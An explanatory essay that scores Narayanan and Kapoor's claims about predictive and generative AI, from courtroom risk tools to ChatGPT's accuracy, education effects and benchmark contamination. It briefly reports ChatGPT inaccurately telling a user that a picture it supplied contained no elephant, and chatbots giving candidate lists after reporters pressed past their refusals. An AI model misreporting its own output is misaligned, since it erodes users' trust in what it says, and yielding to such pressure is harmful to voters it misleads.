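# How critics of predictive AI assess generative AI, and how their predictions fared

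## Who are the critics of predictive AI, and why do they treat generative AI differently?

Predictive AI forecasts what particular people will do, or what will happen to them, to guide decisions about them. A court might use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, or an employer to predict how well an applicant would perform. Generative AI produces content such as text, images or computer code. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer who went to Princeton for a doctorate, became known for arguing that much predictive AI does not work. They have judged generative AI more favorably, as useful but overhyped, and since 2022 they have made many specific claims about what it can do and how it will develop. Much of this appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, which was called AI Snake Oil until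 September 2025.

Other researchers share the complaint about prediction. Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas wrote its most systematic version with them, and the sociologist Matthew Salganik taught a course with Narayanan in 2020 on the limits to prediction. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues object that policy debates assume AI tools work as intended. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, an article in AI as Normal Technology, recommends their work.

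### The charge against predictive AI

In November 2019 Narayanan gave a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, arguing that much of what companies were selling as AI did not and could not work. The first example was a hiring tool that Narayanan called "an elaborate random number generator". The company selling it claimed to assess personality and job suitability from body language and speech patterns in a thirty-second video, not from what the candidate said.

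That was an informed guess at the time. In a later talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, Narayanan described a journalist's experiment that added a bookshelf to the background of a video and, in another trial, compared scores with and without glasses. The scores changed radically. The tool was therefore responding to things unrelated to the job, though the experiment did not measure how well its scores tracked performance. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) found in *AI Snake Oil* that the vendors had released no verifiable evidence that their products were effective.

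COMPAS, a courtroom tool, uses 137 facts about a defendant to estimate the risk of another crime. In a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, it was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and number of prior offences was right 67% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the fair reading is a tie, but even that is a poor result for a tool with 137 inputs. The data also record re-arrest, not crime, so some of the tool's apparent skill may come from predicting whom the police will arrest.

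In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues made a general argument from such cases. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 applications in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and someone acts on the prediction. They then checked whether seven objections applied to eight of the most consequential applications. All seven applied to all eight, although the evidence was sometimes partial or circumstantial, often because developers disclosed so little.

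Some of the objections would apply even if the predictions were perfectly accurate. One proposed score for allocating donated kidneys ranked patients by how much longer a transplant would help them live. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have moved up the queue, so the score would have given people a reason not to look after their kidneys. Another tool, ImpactPro from the health company Optum, predicted the wrong thing. It used the forecast cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need, which understates the need of people with poor access to care because less is spent on them.

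### Why better models do not remove the limit

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Princeton researchers ran in 2017. They gave hundreds of entrants 12,942 pieces of information about each child, gathered between birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades. They scored entries by R², where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is a perfect prediction. The best entry for grades reached 0.19. The best models hardly improved on a four-variable linear regression, a method about a century old.

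Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to ask why. They split the expected error of any prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

X is everything on record about a child, Y is the grade the child later gets, and f(X) is the model's prediction. Children with identical records will still get different grades. The average variance in grades among such children, E[Var(Y | X)], is the irreducible error. No model can reduce it, because the records contain nothing that distinguishes these children. The rest is learning error, the distance between the model's prediction and the true average for children with the same records. Better algorithms and more cases reduce only the learning error.

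Interviews with 40 of the families illustrate the equation. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games, until his mother put a stop to it. A girl called Bella lost her father, and her schoolwork got much worse. Both events happened after the researchers had finished collecting their data, when the children were nine, so the data could not include them.

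Collecting more facts about each person shrinks the irreducible error but makes learning harder. A model with 1,000 features and their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters to estimate, and the Challenge's training data covered 2,121 children.

This argument is stronger for one kind of task than for prediction in general. Lundberg and colleagues studied a single outcome and did not estimate how much of the error was irreducible. They expect exceptions where the time horizon is very short or where a person's past value on some measure is a good guide to the next one, and they leave open what large administrative datasets might achieve. A tool with low accuracy can also still be useful, since human judges may do worse. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges with a model in bail decisions could cut pretrial detention by 40% with no increase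 in crime. Narayanan had similarly conceded in 2019 that simple formulas often beat experienced experts. He argued that in such cases a short, public points system would usually do as well as the AI, and people could see how it worked.

### Why generation is different

In December 2023, Narayanan explained the difference by comparing each kind of AI with what people can do, O'Regan reports in *AI hope versus hype*. Generative AI speeds up tasks people can already do, such as writing text or making images, while predictive AI is used for tasks nobody can do reliably, such as identifying who will turn out to be a good employee. Human ability shows that the generative tasks are possible, but gives no such assurance about prediction.

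Their other reason concerns feedback. According to AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, AI improves fastest where there is little ambiguity and plenty of data. A face-recognition system learns from pairs of photographs labeled to show whether they depict the same person, and a Go program can play itself as many times as needed. Prose fits this description less neatly, since no essay is the single correct one. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Many different continuations may serve a reader equally well, whereas a forecast of Bella's grades has to match a single outcome six years away. Code is easier to check than prose because a programmer can run it to see whether it works.

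So the case against predictive AI doesn't limit how good generative AI can get, or guarantee that it will work well. In 2019 Narayanan put tasks that automate judgement, such as grading essays and detecting hate speech, in a separate category. He said AI would never be perfect at them because reasonable people disagree about the right answer. People now give LLMs a lot of this work. The limits on prediction also still apply in full if someone asks a chatbot which applicant will do well.

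Narayanan and Kapoor blame much of the public confusion on the word "AI". In their book, they imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any form of transport. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers call their vehicle dealers to ask when faster models will arrive, and fraudsters prosper. Similarly, they argue, the real progress of chatbots makes software that scores loan applicants seem more credible, though the two have little in common.

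Three more terms come up often in arguments about generative AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary widely, and some are based on economically valuable tasks instead.

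### From snake oil to normal technology

The emphasis of their work has moved several times.

- November 2019: the talk, which was almost entirely about predictive AI. Narayanan put the slides online for what he assumed would be a handful of colleagues. As AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* recounts, people downloaded them tens of thousands of times.
- August 2022: the newsletter, along with plans for a book. Narayanan and Kapoor now asked where AI works as well as where it fails, with image generators as an example of success. ChatGPT appeared that November and they gave their first assessment of it in December.
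- September 2024: the book, *AI Snake Oil*. AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* lists a chapter on the long history behind generative AI, next to two on prediction and others on existential risk and social media.
- April 2025: the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. Here they turned from present products to the coming decades, arguing that AI will be transformative in the way electricity was, and about as gradual.
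- September 2025: the newsletter took the essay's name. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, described this as a shift away from AI's present and near-term effects towards the medium term.
- November 2026: STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a nonprofit research organisation that they started with the researcher Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their agenda includes measuring AI's progress towards automating AI research, and reforming institutions so that they can cope.

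ChatGPT led Narayanan and his co-author to rebalance their book, but by his account they changed none of their positions. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that they had always thought the progress in generative AI was real, but that he would not have predicted its arrival as a consumer technology.

In the same interview he warned that anyone who tells people how to think about all types of AI at once is oversimplifying. The 2025 essay comes rather close to doing that, and a later piece on AI as Normal Technology says the essay's view covers all the technologies called AI. The essay can be defended on the grounds that the old distinction was about whether a system works, while the essay is about how quickly working systems change a society. But it also uses evidence about predictive AI to support claims about AI in general. One of its reasons for expecting slow adoption in high-stakes settings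 is that most predictive AI still runs on decades-old statistical methods, which may not tell us much about chatbots and coding tools.

### How to score a prediction

The two have also checked other people's forecasts, and one of those checks shows how easily the test of a forecast can change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than they did within five years. In 2022 AI Snake Oil counted this as a failure because AI had not come close to replacing radiologists. Hinton's advice certainly implied replacement, but his five-year forecast was about doing better, which has to be measured differently. That same year, Hinton denied having predicted replacement at all.

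A fair score therefore starts from the original wording, the date and any conditions. Four verdicts then cover the cases:

- Held: the evidence up to December 2026 bears the claim out as worded.
- Failed: the evidence contradicts it.
- Mixed: part of it came true, or good evidence points both ways.
- Not yet due: its date has not arrived, or its condition has not been met.

Conditional statements need the last label surprisingly often. The 2025 essay warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. Nobody can score that warning until someone has taken such measures and it is clear whether AI is normal technology.

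Undated claims are harder to judge. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the engineer Dan Luu reviewed the forecasts of Zitron, another prominent AI critic, who described Meta as a dying company in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22% in both 2024 and 2025, but a defender could still say that the company will die eventually. The only workable rule is to judge such a claim on the evidence so far and revise the judgment if the evidence changes. Luu also judged results separately from reasoning, since a forecaster can be right by luck or wrong despite decent reasoning.

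Generous scoring can make a forecaster look far more accurate. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86%, but Luu checked the same predictions and found 7%. Precise questions can fail to measure what matters. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a forecasting question that defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions. The question is easy to resolve, but exam performance is weak evidence of whether AI can replace a professional.

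The normal-technology view is the hardest one here to score. Narayanan and Kapoor have called its core "a very weak claim", and many readers find it almost tautological, so it should earn no credit merely for being true. They have also said that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. The specific expectations they attach to the view can be scored. These describe what they see as the median outcome, without probabilities, so a single miss should not discredit the view, but a run of misses in the same direction should.

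Narayanan's central claim in 2019 was that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than manual scoring with a few features. He called the claim falsifiable when he made it and offered it as the prudent view on the evidence then available, but he set no date. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, from 2025, may challenge it. It reports that language models working from essays predicted those outcomes about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better, in a sample of people born in Britain in 1958. But Narayanan's claim compared AI with a short points score, not with genetic data or experts. His claim has held so far, though it has had few direct tests.

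## What did they say about ChatGPT in 2022, and what happened?

On 6 December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT opened to the public, Narayanan and Kapoor published their first assessment of it in AI Snake Oil. They titled the post *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator. But it can still be amazingly useful*, and they meant both claims. The post is easier to score than most of their writing because it names particular uses.

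### What "bullshit" meant

They took the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech intended to persuade without regard for the truth. Mishra (2023), who reread Frankfurt with ChatGPT in mind, picked out his point that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, has to think he knows the truth. For example, a job applicant bluffing through an interview may say many true things, but only because true things tend to sound right.

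Their argument about LLMs has the same structure. Developers train a model to produce plausible text, which is often true, so the model often produces true statements as a side effect. When the plausible answer and the true answer differ, nothing in that training favors the true one. OpenAI had acknowledged that ChatGPT's training contained no source of truth. In The Markup's *Decoding the Hype About AI* (2023), Narayanan told Julia Angwin that they meant the term "in a relatively precise sense" and not as a moral judgment.

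The argument doesn't establish how often plausible text is false, and Narayanan and Kapoor knew this. They reported that when researchers asked an LLM to judge its own proposed answers, it did far better than chance, so models seemed to gain some ability to tell true from false while learning to sound convincing. But models were becoming more convincing just as quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that even experts were finding the mistakes harder to spot.

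The premise about training has weakened since then. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers software can check, which provides a source of truth for subjects such as mathematics and code. Chatbots now search the web before answering many questions, which gives them documents to work from. Neither was part of the ChatGPT that Narayanan and Kapoor tried.

### Three kinds of useful task

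They expected LLMs to be extremely useful for tasks where their lack of a source of truth did little harm, such as tasks with answers that are easy to check. If a chatbot points out a bug in a program, the programmer can usually see whether the bug is there, so a wrong answer wastes only a minute or two.

Another was work where truth doesn't matter, such as fiction, jokes and made-up pictures. LLMs in 2022 could process only a small amount of text at a time and were far from writing whole novels, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no fundamental barrier to improvement. A commenter objected that truth matters in fiction, because a story that draws on nothing true is forgettable.

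The last was translation, where the training data contain correct answers. Many web pages exist in several languages, and a model can presumably work out which passages correspond. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, already translated about as well as systems built for translation.

A footnote explains why even matching pages may be unnecessary. Researchers can represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. If they do this separately for English and German, the two sets of lists turn out to have roughly the same geometry:

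y ≈ Wx

Here x is the embedding of an English word such as "dog", y is the embedding of its German equivalent, and W is a single table of numbers that works for the whole vocabulary. An algorithm can find W without a dictionary. According to the footnote, LLMs work quite differently in detail, but the example shows that text can contain translations that nobody has labeled.

### The claims as they worded them

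Apart from a remark on misinformation, which has a longer history of its own, the post makes five claims that later evidence can test:

- Everyday use: it was "far from obvious that people will soon be using chatbots in their everyday lives", whether for learning, as a replacement for search or as a conversation partner.
- Range of uses: unless accuracy improved, they suspected that "the set of legitimate applications will remain relatively circumscribed".
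- Spotting errors: "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer".
- Education and health: using ChatGPT "in its current form would be a bad idea" for either.
- Generated code: it was "unclear whether this would be faster than manually writing the code".

The claims about everyday use and generated code are doubts, and the fair test of a doubt is whether the doubted thing happened. Strictly speaking, no later event can contradict a doubt, but people who read that something is far from obvious will plan on it not happening.

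### Everyday use

ChatGPT gained users quickly. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported 700 million weekly users in 2025. The company passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December it was reporting more than 1.2 billion a week, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews (2026), which cites Bloomberg. These are the company's own counts, and someone who asks one question a week may count the same as someone who asks fifty, but no reasonable correction would bring the numbers low enough to support the doubt about ChatGPT's adoption.

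The best evidence on what people do with ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI economists and outside researchers studied 1.5 million conversations. Tutoring made up about 10% of messages, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about 250 million tutoring messages. Information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use.

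OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled about one search-like query for every five on Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained how it compared the two. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), the company counts a search whenever a question causes ChatGPT to look something up on the web, so the total depends partly on how readily the software does that. Survey data depend less on such choices, and they show that searching with chatbots is common. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users searched for information with them, or roughly a fifth of all adults. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) puts that share at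 about four in ten.

There is less evidence on ChatGPT as a conversation partner. ClawBeat reports that 250 million people use ChatGPT's voice mode each week, but that includes people who only dictate. Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression was a relatively small share of use. The doubt proved wrong for learning and search, and the result for conversation is mixed.

Their prediction had a reasonable basis. GPT-3 had been out for two and a half years, and people had predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of applications at its release, but the only mainstream product was GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. They expected ChatGPT to follow the same pattern, although it was a different sort of product, a free chatbot that anyone could open in a browser. An early sign of the coming boom appeared on the day of the post, when Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation, replied that he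 had just shown ChatGPT to a law partner, a fund operator, an educator and a game designer, and that all of them immediately saw uses for it despite its limits. Upcarta's page on *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* (2022) preserves the reply.

People also used ChatGPT for more than the three kinds of task. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a relatively small share. Practical guidance was the largest group, at about 29%, and includes requests such as a personal workout plan. A workout plan has no single correct version, but the user can partly judge whether it suits them, so it is close to an easy-to-check task. Information-seeking is the use the critics warned against. Entertainment fits their list better, and users now make 1.5 billion images a week with ChatGPT.

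Narayanan went further in January 2023, telling The Markup that the internet and smartphones had reshaped whole industries and that he didn't think LLMs were "even on that scale". Two years later, he and Kapoor compared AI with electricity. The two views are hard to reconcile, though the later one is not quite a retraction because it was about AI as a whole over decades.

### Did accuracy improve enough?

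The claim about the range of uses depends on whether accuracy improved. In 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor asked ChatGPT some basic questions about information security, and most of the answers sounded plausible but were wrong. They wrote that even a 10% failure rate is too high for many applications.

Many of the recent measurements come from tests that several groups ran before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that Forum AI had put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four chatbots. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) followed in September with *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and AI search tools and checked a sample from October for accuracy. Gardner (2026) announced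 the results of this test, which McQue covered for NPR, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

| Test in 2026 | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May | At least one factual error, on election questions | Nearly 36% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, September | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, on general questions in English | 29% |
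| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, September | Could meaningfully mislead a user | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Outdated or inaccurate, on how to vote | 13.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Could mislead a voter, on how to vote | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Clear factual error, across all election questions | 5.1% |

Much of the spread in results comes from what each group asked and what it counted. An answer that leaves out a detail fails one test but may pass another. The choice of chatbot also made a large difference. Gardner reports that on voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers. The testers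 said they had compared that interface with the website and got similar results, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

These questions are hard because registration deadlines and ballot rules differ between thousands of American jurisdictions and change from one election to the next. The results therefore probably overstate how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong. Even so, about 86% of the answers on how to vote were accurate and current. This is a large improvement on the chatbot that failed most of a handful of basic questions in 2022, although the comparison is rough.

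Progress has not been steady on every measure. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. The ten leading chatbots gave false claims in response to 35% of NewsGuard's news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. A year later, NPR and NewsGuard tested how AI systems handle falsehoods spread by foreign states. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots mostly challenged the falsehoods and did better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than ordinary search, but still resisted most of the falsehoods.

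That result bears on another worry in the post. Google's knowledge panels, the boxes of facts beside its search results, were already notorious for errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought that replacing them with an LLM could make things much worse. The worry has been partly borne out, since AI summaries, the closest thing to that replacement, are worse on propaganda, but chatbots that search the web are an improvement.

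Accuracy improved, and the range of uses widened. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction applied only if accuracy stayed the same, so under the rule for conditional claims the verdict is "not yet due", and the prediction will probably never come due. It also deserves little credit for surviving, since it depends heavily on which uses count as "legitimate". Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots in 2025, when the failure rate NewsGuard reported was more than three times the 10% yardstick. Evidently many of them didn't wait for the accuracy that Narayanan and Kapoor thought necessary. A defender can reply that popular uses aren't always legitimate ones. That reply has some merit for questions about voting rules, where only the best of the three chatbots with published rates came close to 10%.

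### Can users tell when an answer is wrong?

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, ran into the problem within days of ChatGPT's release. Users posted thousands of incorrect answers generated with it, and because these were written in the style of good answers, experts had to vet each one. The site banned ChatGPT-generated answers within a week.

The problem has persisted since that version of the software. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in many of Forum AI's cases, the chatbots delivered biased or inaccurate information with a confidence that made it more misleading. In Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* (2025), Narayanan said that courts had penalized many lawyers for filing briefs with invented citations. He suspected that press coverage had declined only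 because such cases had become too common to be news.

The lawyers are a more awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor than they may appear. Anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute, but the lawyers didn't check theirs. Using a chatbot for tasks with easily checked answers is therefore safe only if people check them.

Their wording was also too strong for chatbots in 2026. A user who doesn't know the answer can now often follow a link to check it. The election researchers collected 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. Chatbots also no longer always produce something convincing. In one set of voting questions in English, 14% got a refusal, an error or no answer. But none of these tests measured how often users notice a mistake, which is what the claim is about. The claim was right about the ChatGPT of 2022, which gave no links, but the verdict is mixed for today's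 chatbots.

### Education and health

Narayanan said in The Markup that he feared people would use ChatGPT as a learning tool and accidentally learn false things.

Good evidence on learning took years to arrive. In March, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers for a Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, and found 20 with strong causal evidence, none of which tested students in American schools. Stanford SCALE's November update (2026), under the same title, raised the total to 52, including five new studies of students in American schools. Summaries that pool many weaker studies are less useful than they look, and Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports an audit that found serious flaws in them.

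The March review found that students did better at mathematics practice, programming projects and writing while they had access to AI. When researchers tested them without it, the effects were mixed. In some studies the gains reversed, according to the OECD report cited in Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*. Tutoring programs designed to give step-by-step reasoning instead of answers looked more promising than general chatbots.

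By November the pattern was clearer. Walker, Fesler and colleagues concluded that AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand new material. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

The warning was therefore only partly right, and its reasoning held up less well than its conclusion. The reviewers' main concern is that students skip the thinking, which would be a problem even if every answer were correct. In their 2022 post, Narayanan and Kapoor said it was silly to think that essay-writing chatbots would doom universities, and that the death of the homework essay would be good for learning. The second claim can only be true if teachers stop setting work that a chatbot can do. In 2025, Narayanan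 said he uses AI with his own young children because it is fun and educational, and to teach them what it is.

The claim about health was limited to ChatGPT "in its current form", meaning the version of December 2022. That version produced a text on how crushed porcelain in breast milk could support an infant's digestion. The claim held for that version, though the evidence is a set of examples rather than a measured error rate. Election tests don't show whether it also holds for the chatbots of 2026. Health questions could be easier for chatbots because medical knowledge is far better documented than a county's registration deadlines, or harder because a patient may leave out the one symptom that matters.

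### Generated code

Narayanan and Kapoor treated finding bugs and writing programs as separate uses. A programmer can in theory verify generated code, but reading someone else's code carefully takes time, and they weren't sure that generating it would save time overall. They were also concerned about security, citing a study in which Copilot generated insecure code 40% of the time. They noted that the study didn't compare Copilot with human programmers, so it could not show that Copilot made security worse. They were more hopeful about generating simple scripts for people who can't program.

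To find out whether coding tools make programmers faster, researchers have to time people at work. The tools' popularity can't settle the question, since a programmer may enjoy using something that doesn't save time. Coding agents, which run and test their own code before anyone reads it, have also changed the work that needs to be timed, so we can't reach a conclusion until there is evidence on them.

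### What other critics wrote that month

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had already applied the word "bullshit" to Galactica, Meta's LLM for science, on 23 November 2022 in *Stochastic Parrot Galactica*, an episode of their podcast (Bender and Hanna, 2022). Meta had taken down Galactica's public demonstration after three days. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that Galactica was ill-conceived, since accuracy is the whole point of science.

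Three days after Narayanan and Kapoor's post advising users on which tasks to choose, Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji (2022) published a harsher judgment in WIRED, *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap*. They argued that people get hurt when such models fail in use, and that the failures result from choices the builders made. They also asked whether companies should have released the products in the first place, and concluded that systems which fail the people most likely to suffer harm "do not deserve widespread release".

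That is a judgment about what companies ought to do, so the number of users isn't evidence against it. It is also hard to reconcile with another part of their article, where they say that letting a diverse range of people probe a model is crucial for finding its faults and a prerequisite for improving it. They answer that builders should do much more of this work before release, instead of leaving it to unpaid volunteers from the groups most at risk.

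Some of their technical claims can be checked. They wrote that simply rewording a question, or even making a typo, could change a model's response, which made LLMs unreliable for high-stakes uses such as medical translation and content moderation, especially for people with marginalized identities. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed translation among the best uses, but the two positions are compatible, since a system can match other systems on average and still be too inconsistent for a hospital. The disagreement over moderation was wider. Narayanan said in January 2023 that AI was improving at moderation and could spare people a traumatic job, although people should still decide the limits of acceptable speech.

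The midterm tests offer some support for the claim about rewording. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, and all five declined. When its reporters said the user was in a hurry, four of the five produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, Bot Mutiny reports. Voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, against 14% for the same questions in English, and Gardner adds that only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. This is close to the unequal service that Birhane and Raji described. The claim held for sensitivity to wording, but these tests don't show whether medical translation is still unsafe.

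Their claim about negation held up less well. They cited a study by Allyson Ettinger in which a model completed "a robin is" correctly every time and "a robin is not" wrongly every time, giving answers like "bird" to both. Negation, they wrote, was one of the rare linguistic skills that did not improve as models grew. A version of the problem survived into 2025, when the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described asking ChatGPT for a picture of a room without an elephant. The picture included an elephant, and ChatGPT's reply said it didn't. In Narayanan and Mitchell, Narayanan explained that the chatbot passed its request to a separate image generator and could not see the result. Google and OpenAI had just released systems in which the language model makes the picture itself, and from what he had read, these no longer added the elephant. Because that fix came from a change of design,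 it doesn't test the claim about model size, but it means the failure was less persistent than the claim implied.

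## Were they right to distrust exam scores and benchmarks?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published many exam results but little about the model itself, not even its size. The most quoted result was a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. That month, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that OpenAI might have tested the model on its training data. They also thought exams were the wrong test, since a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions.

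### Did GPT-4 remember the answers?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It inflates the score, as it would for a student who had seen the exam paper in advance. Outsiders couldn't search GPT-4's training data, but they knew that it ended in September 2021, and that was enough for an indirect test:

1. Find a source of problems with known dates and difficulty ratings. Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, has both.
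2. Take problems of the same difficulty from before and after the cutoff.
3. Ask the model to solve them all. A model that works out its answers should do about equally well on both groups, while a model that remembers them should do much worse on the later one.

Horace He, a programmer, found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference, since a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would produce this split about once in a million attempts.

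Narayanan and Kapoor looked closer to the cutoff and found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Easy problems might have become harder over the years, but they are unlikely to have done so in a week. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it supplied a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. It had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link.

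This showed that GPT-4 had memorized Codeforces problems, but not that any score OpenAI had published was wrong. The company had used recent problems for its own Codeforces result, which was very poor. Nobody had a clean way to sort the exam questions by date, so Narayanan and Kapoor could only say that OpenAI was unlikely to have avoided contamination on the exams. They had good reason to distrust OpenAI's check, which searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. It would have missed a question whose names and numbers had been changed.

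The bar exam was probably an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI seemed to have used a fresh exam, but they mistakenly left the footnotes out of the emailed version. They also cited a business-school question that ChatGPT got wrong after Melanie Mitchell changed details that wouldn't fool a person. A reader tried Mitchell's prompt on GPT-4 and got the right answer every time.

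### Contamination after GPT-4

The best confirmation came three years later, from OpenAI. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that all of them could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks.

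OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that one of its earlier models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One test required a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2 worked this out by recalling the project's release notes. That problem tested memory more than skill, because a good programmer who had never seen the project would probably have failed it.

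OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so roughly ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks, some of which accept incomplete fixes.

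Contamination is therefore still a problem, but it can't account for most of what models can now do. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported results for the standard version and for a new one limited to vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

| Model | Standard ExploitBench | Vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 |
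|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Contamination would produce a drop like the one from left to right, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, whereas the Codeforces comparison kept difficulty roughly constant. Still, GPT-4 fell to zero on new problems, while Astra solved 39% and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the process. Scores also rose much faster on the new problems, increasing sevenfold from one model to the next, so anyone who looked only at the older, possibly contaminated version would have underestimated the improvement.

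Mathematics is even stronger evidence. In 2026 AI proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so it could not have memorized the proofs. The warning about contamination proved correct. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested that a model which has seen enough similar questions can do well with shallow reasoning. That was a reasonable reading of GPT-4, but it doesn't describe the models of late 2026 well.

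### What does passing a bar exam show?

Their deeper objection would apply even to an exam made up entirely of new questions. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is taken to measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor credited Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for humans lack it when applied to bots. A person who can answer bar exam questions has usually learned habits of reasoning that also help with clients. That connection comes from the way people learn, and nobody had shown that it holds for a model trained on more text than anyone could read. The bar exam also overemphasizes subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) went further, saying that such exams "tell us almost nothing" about LLMs.

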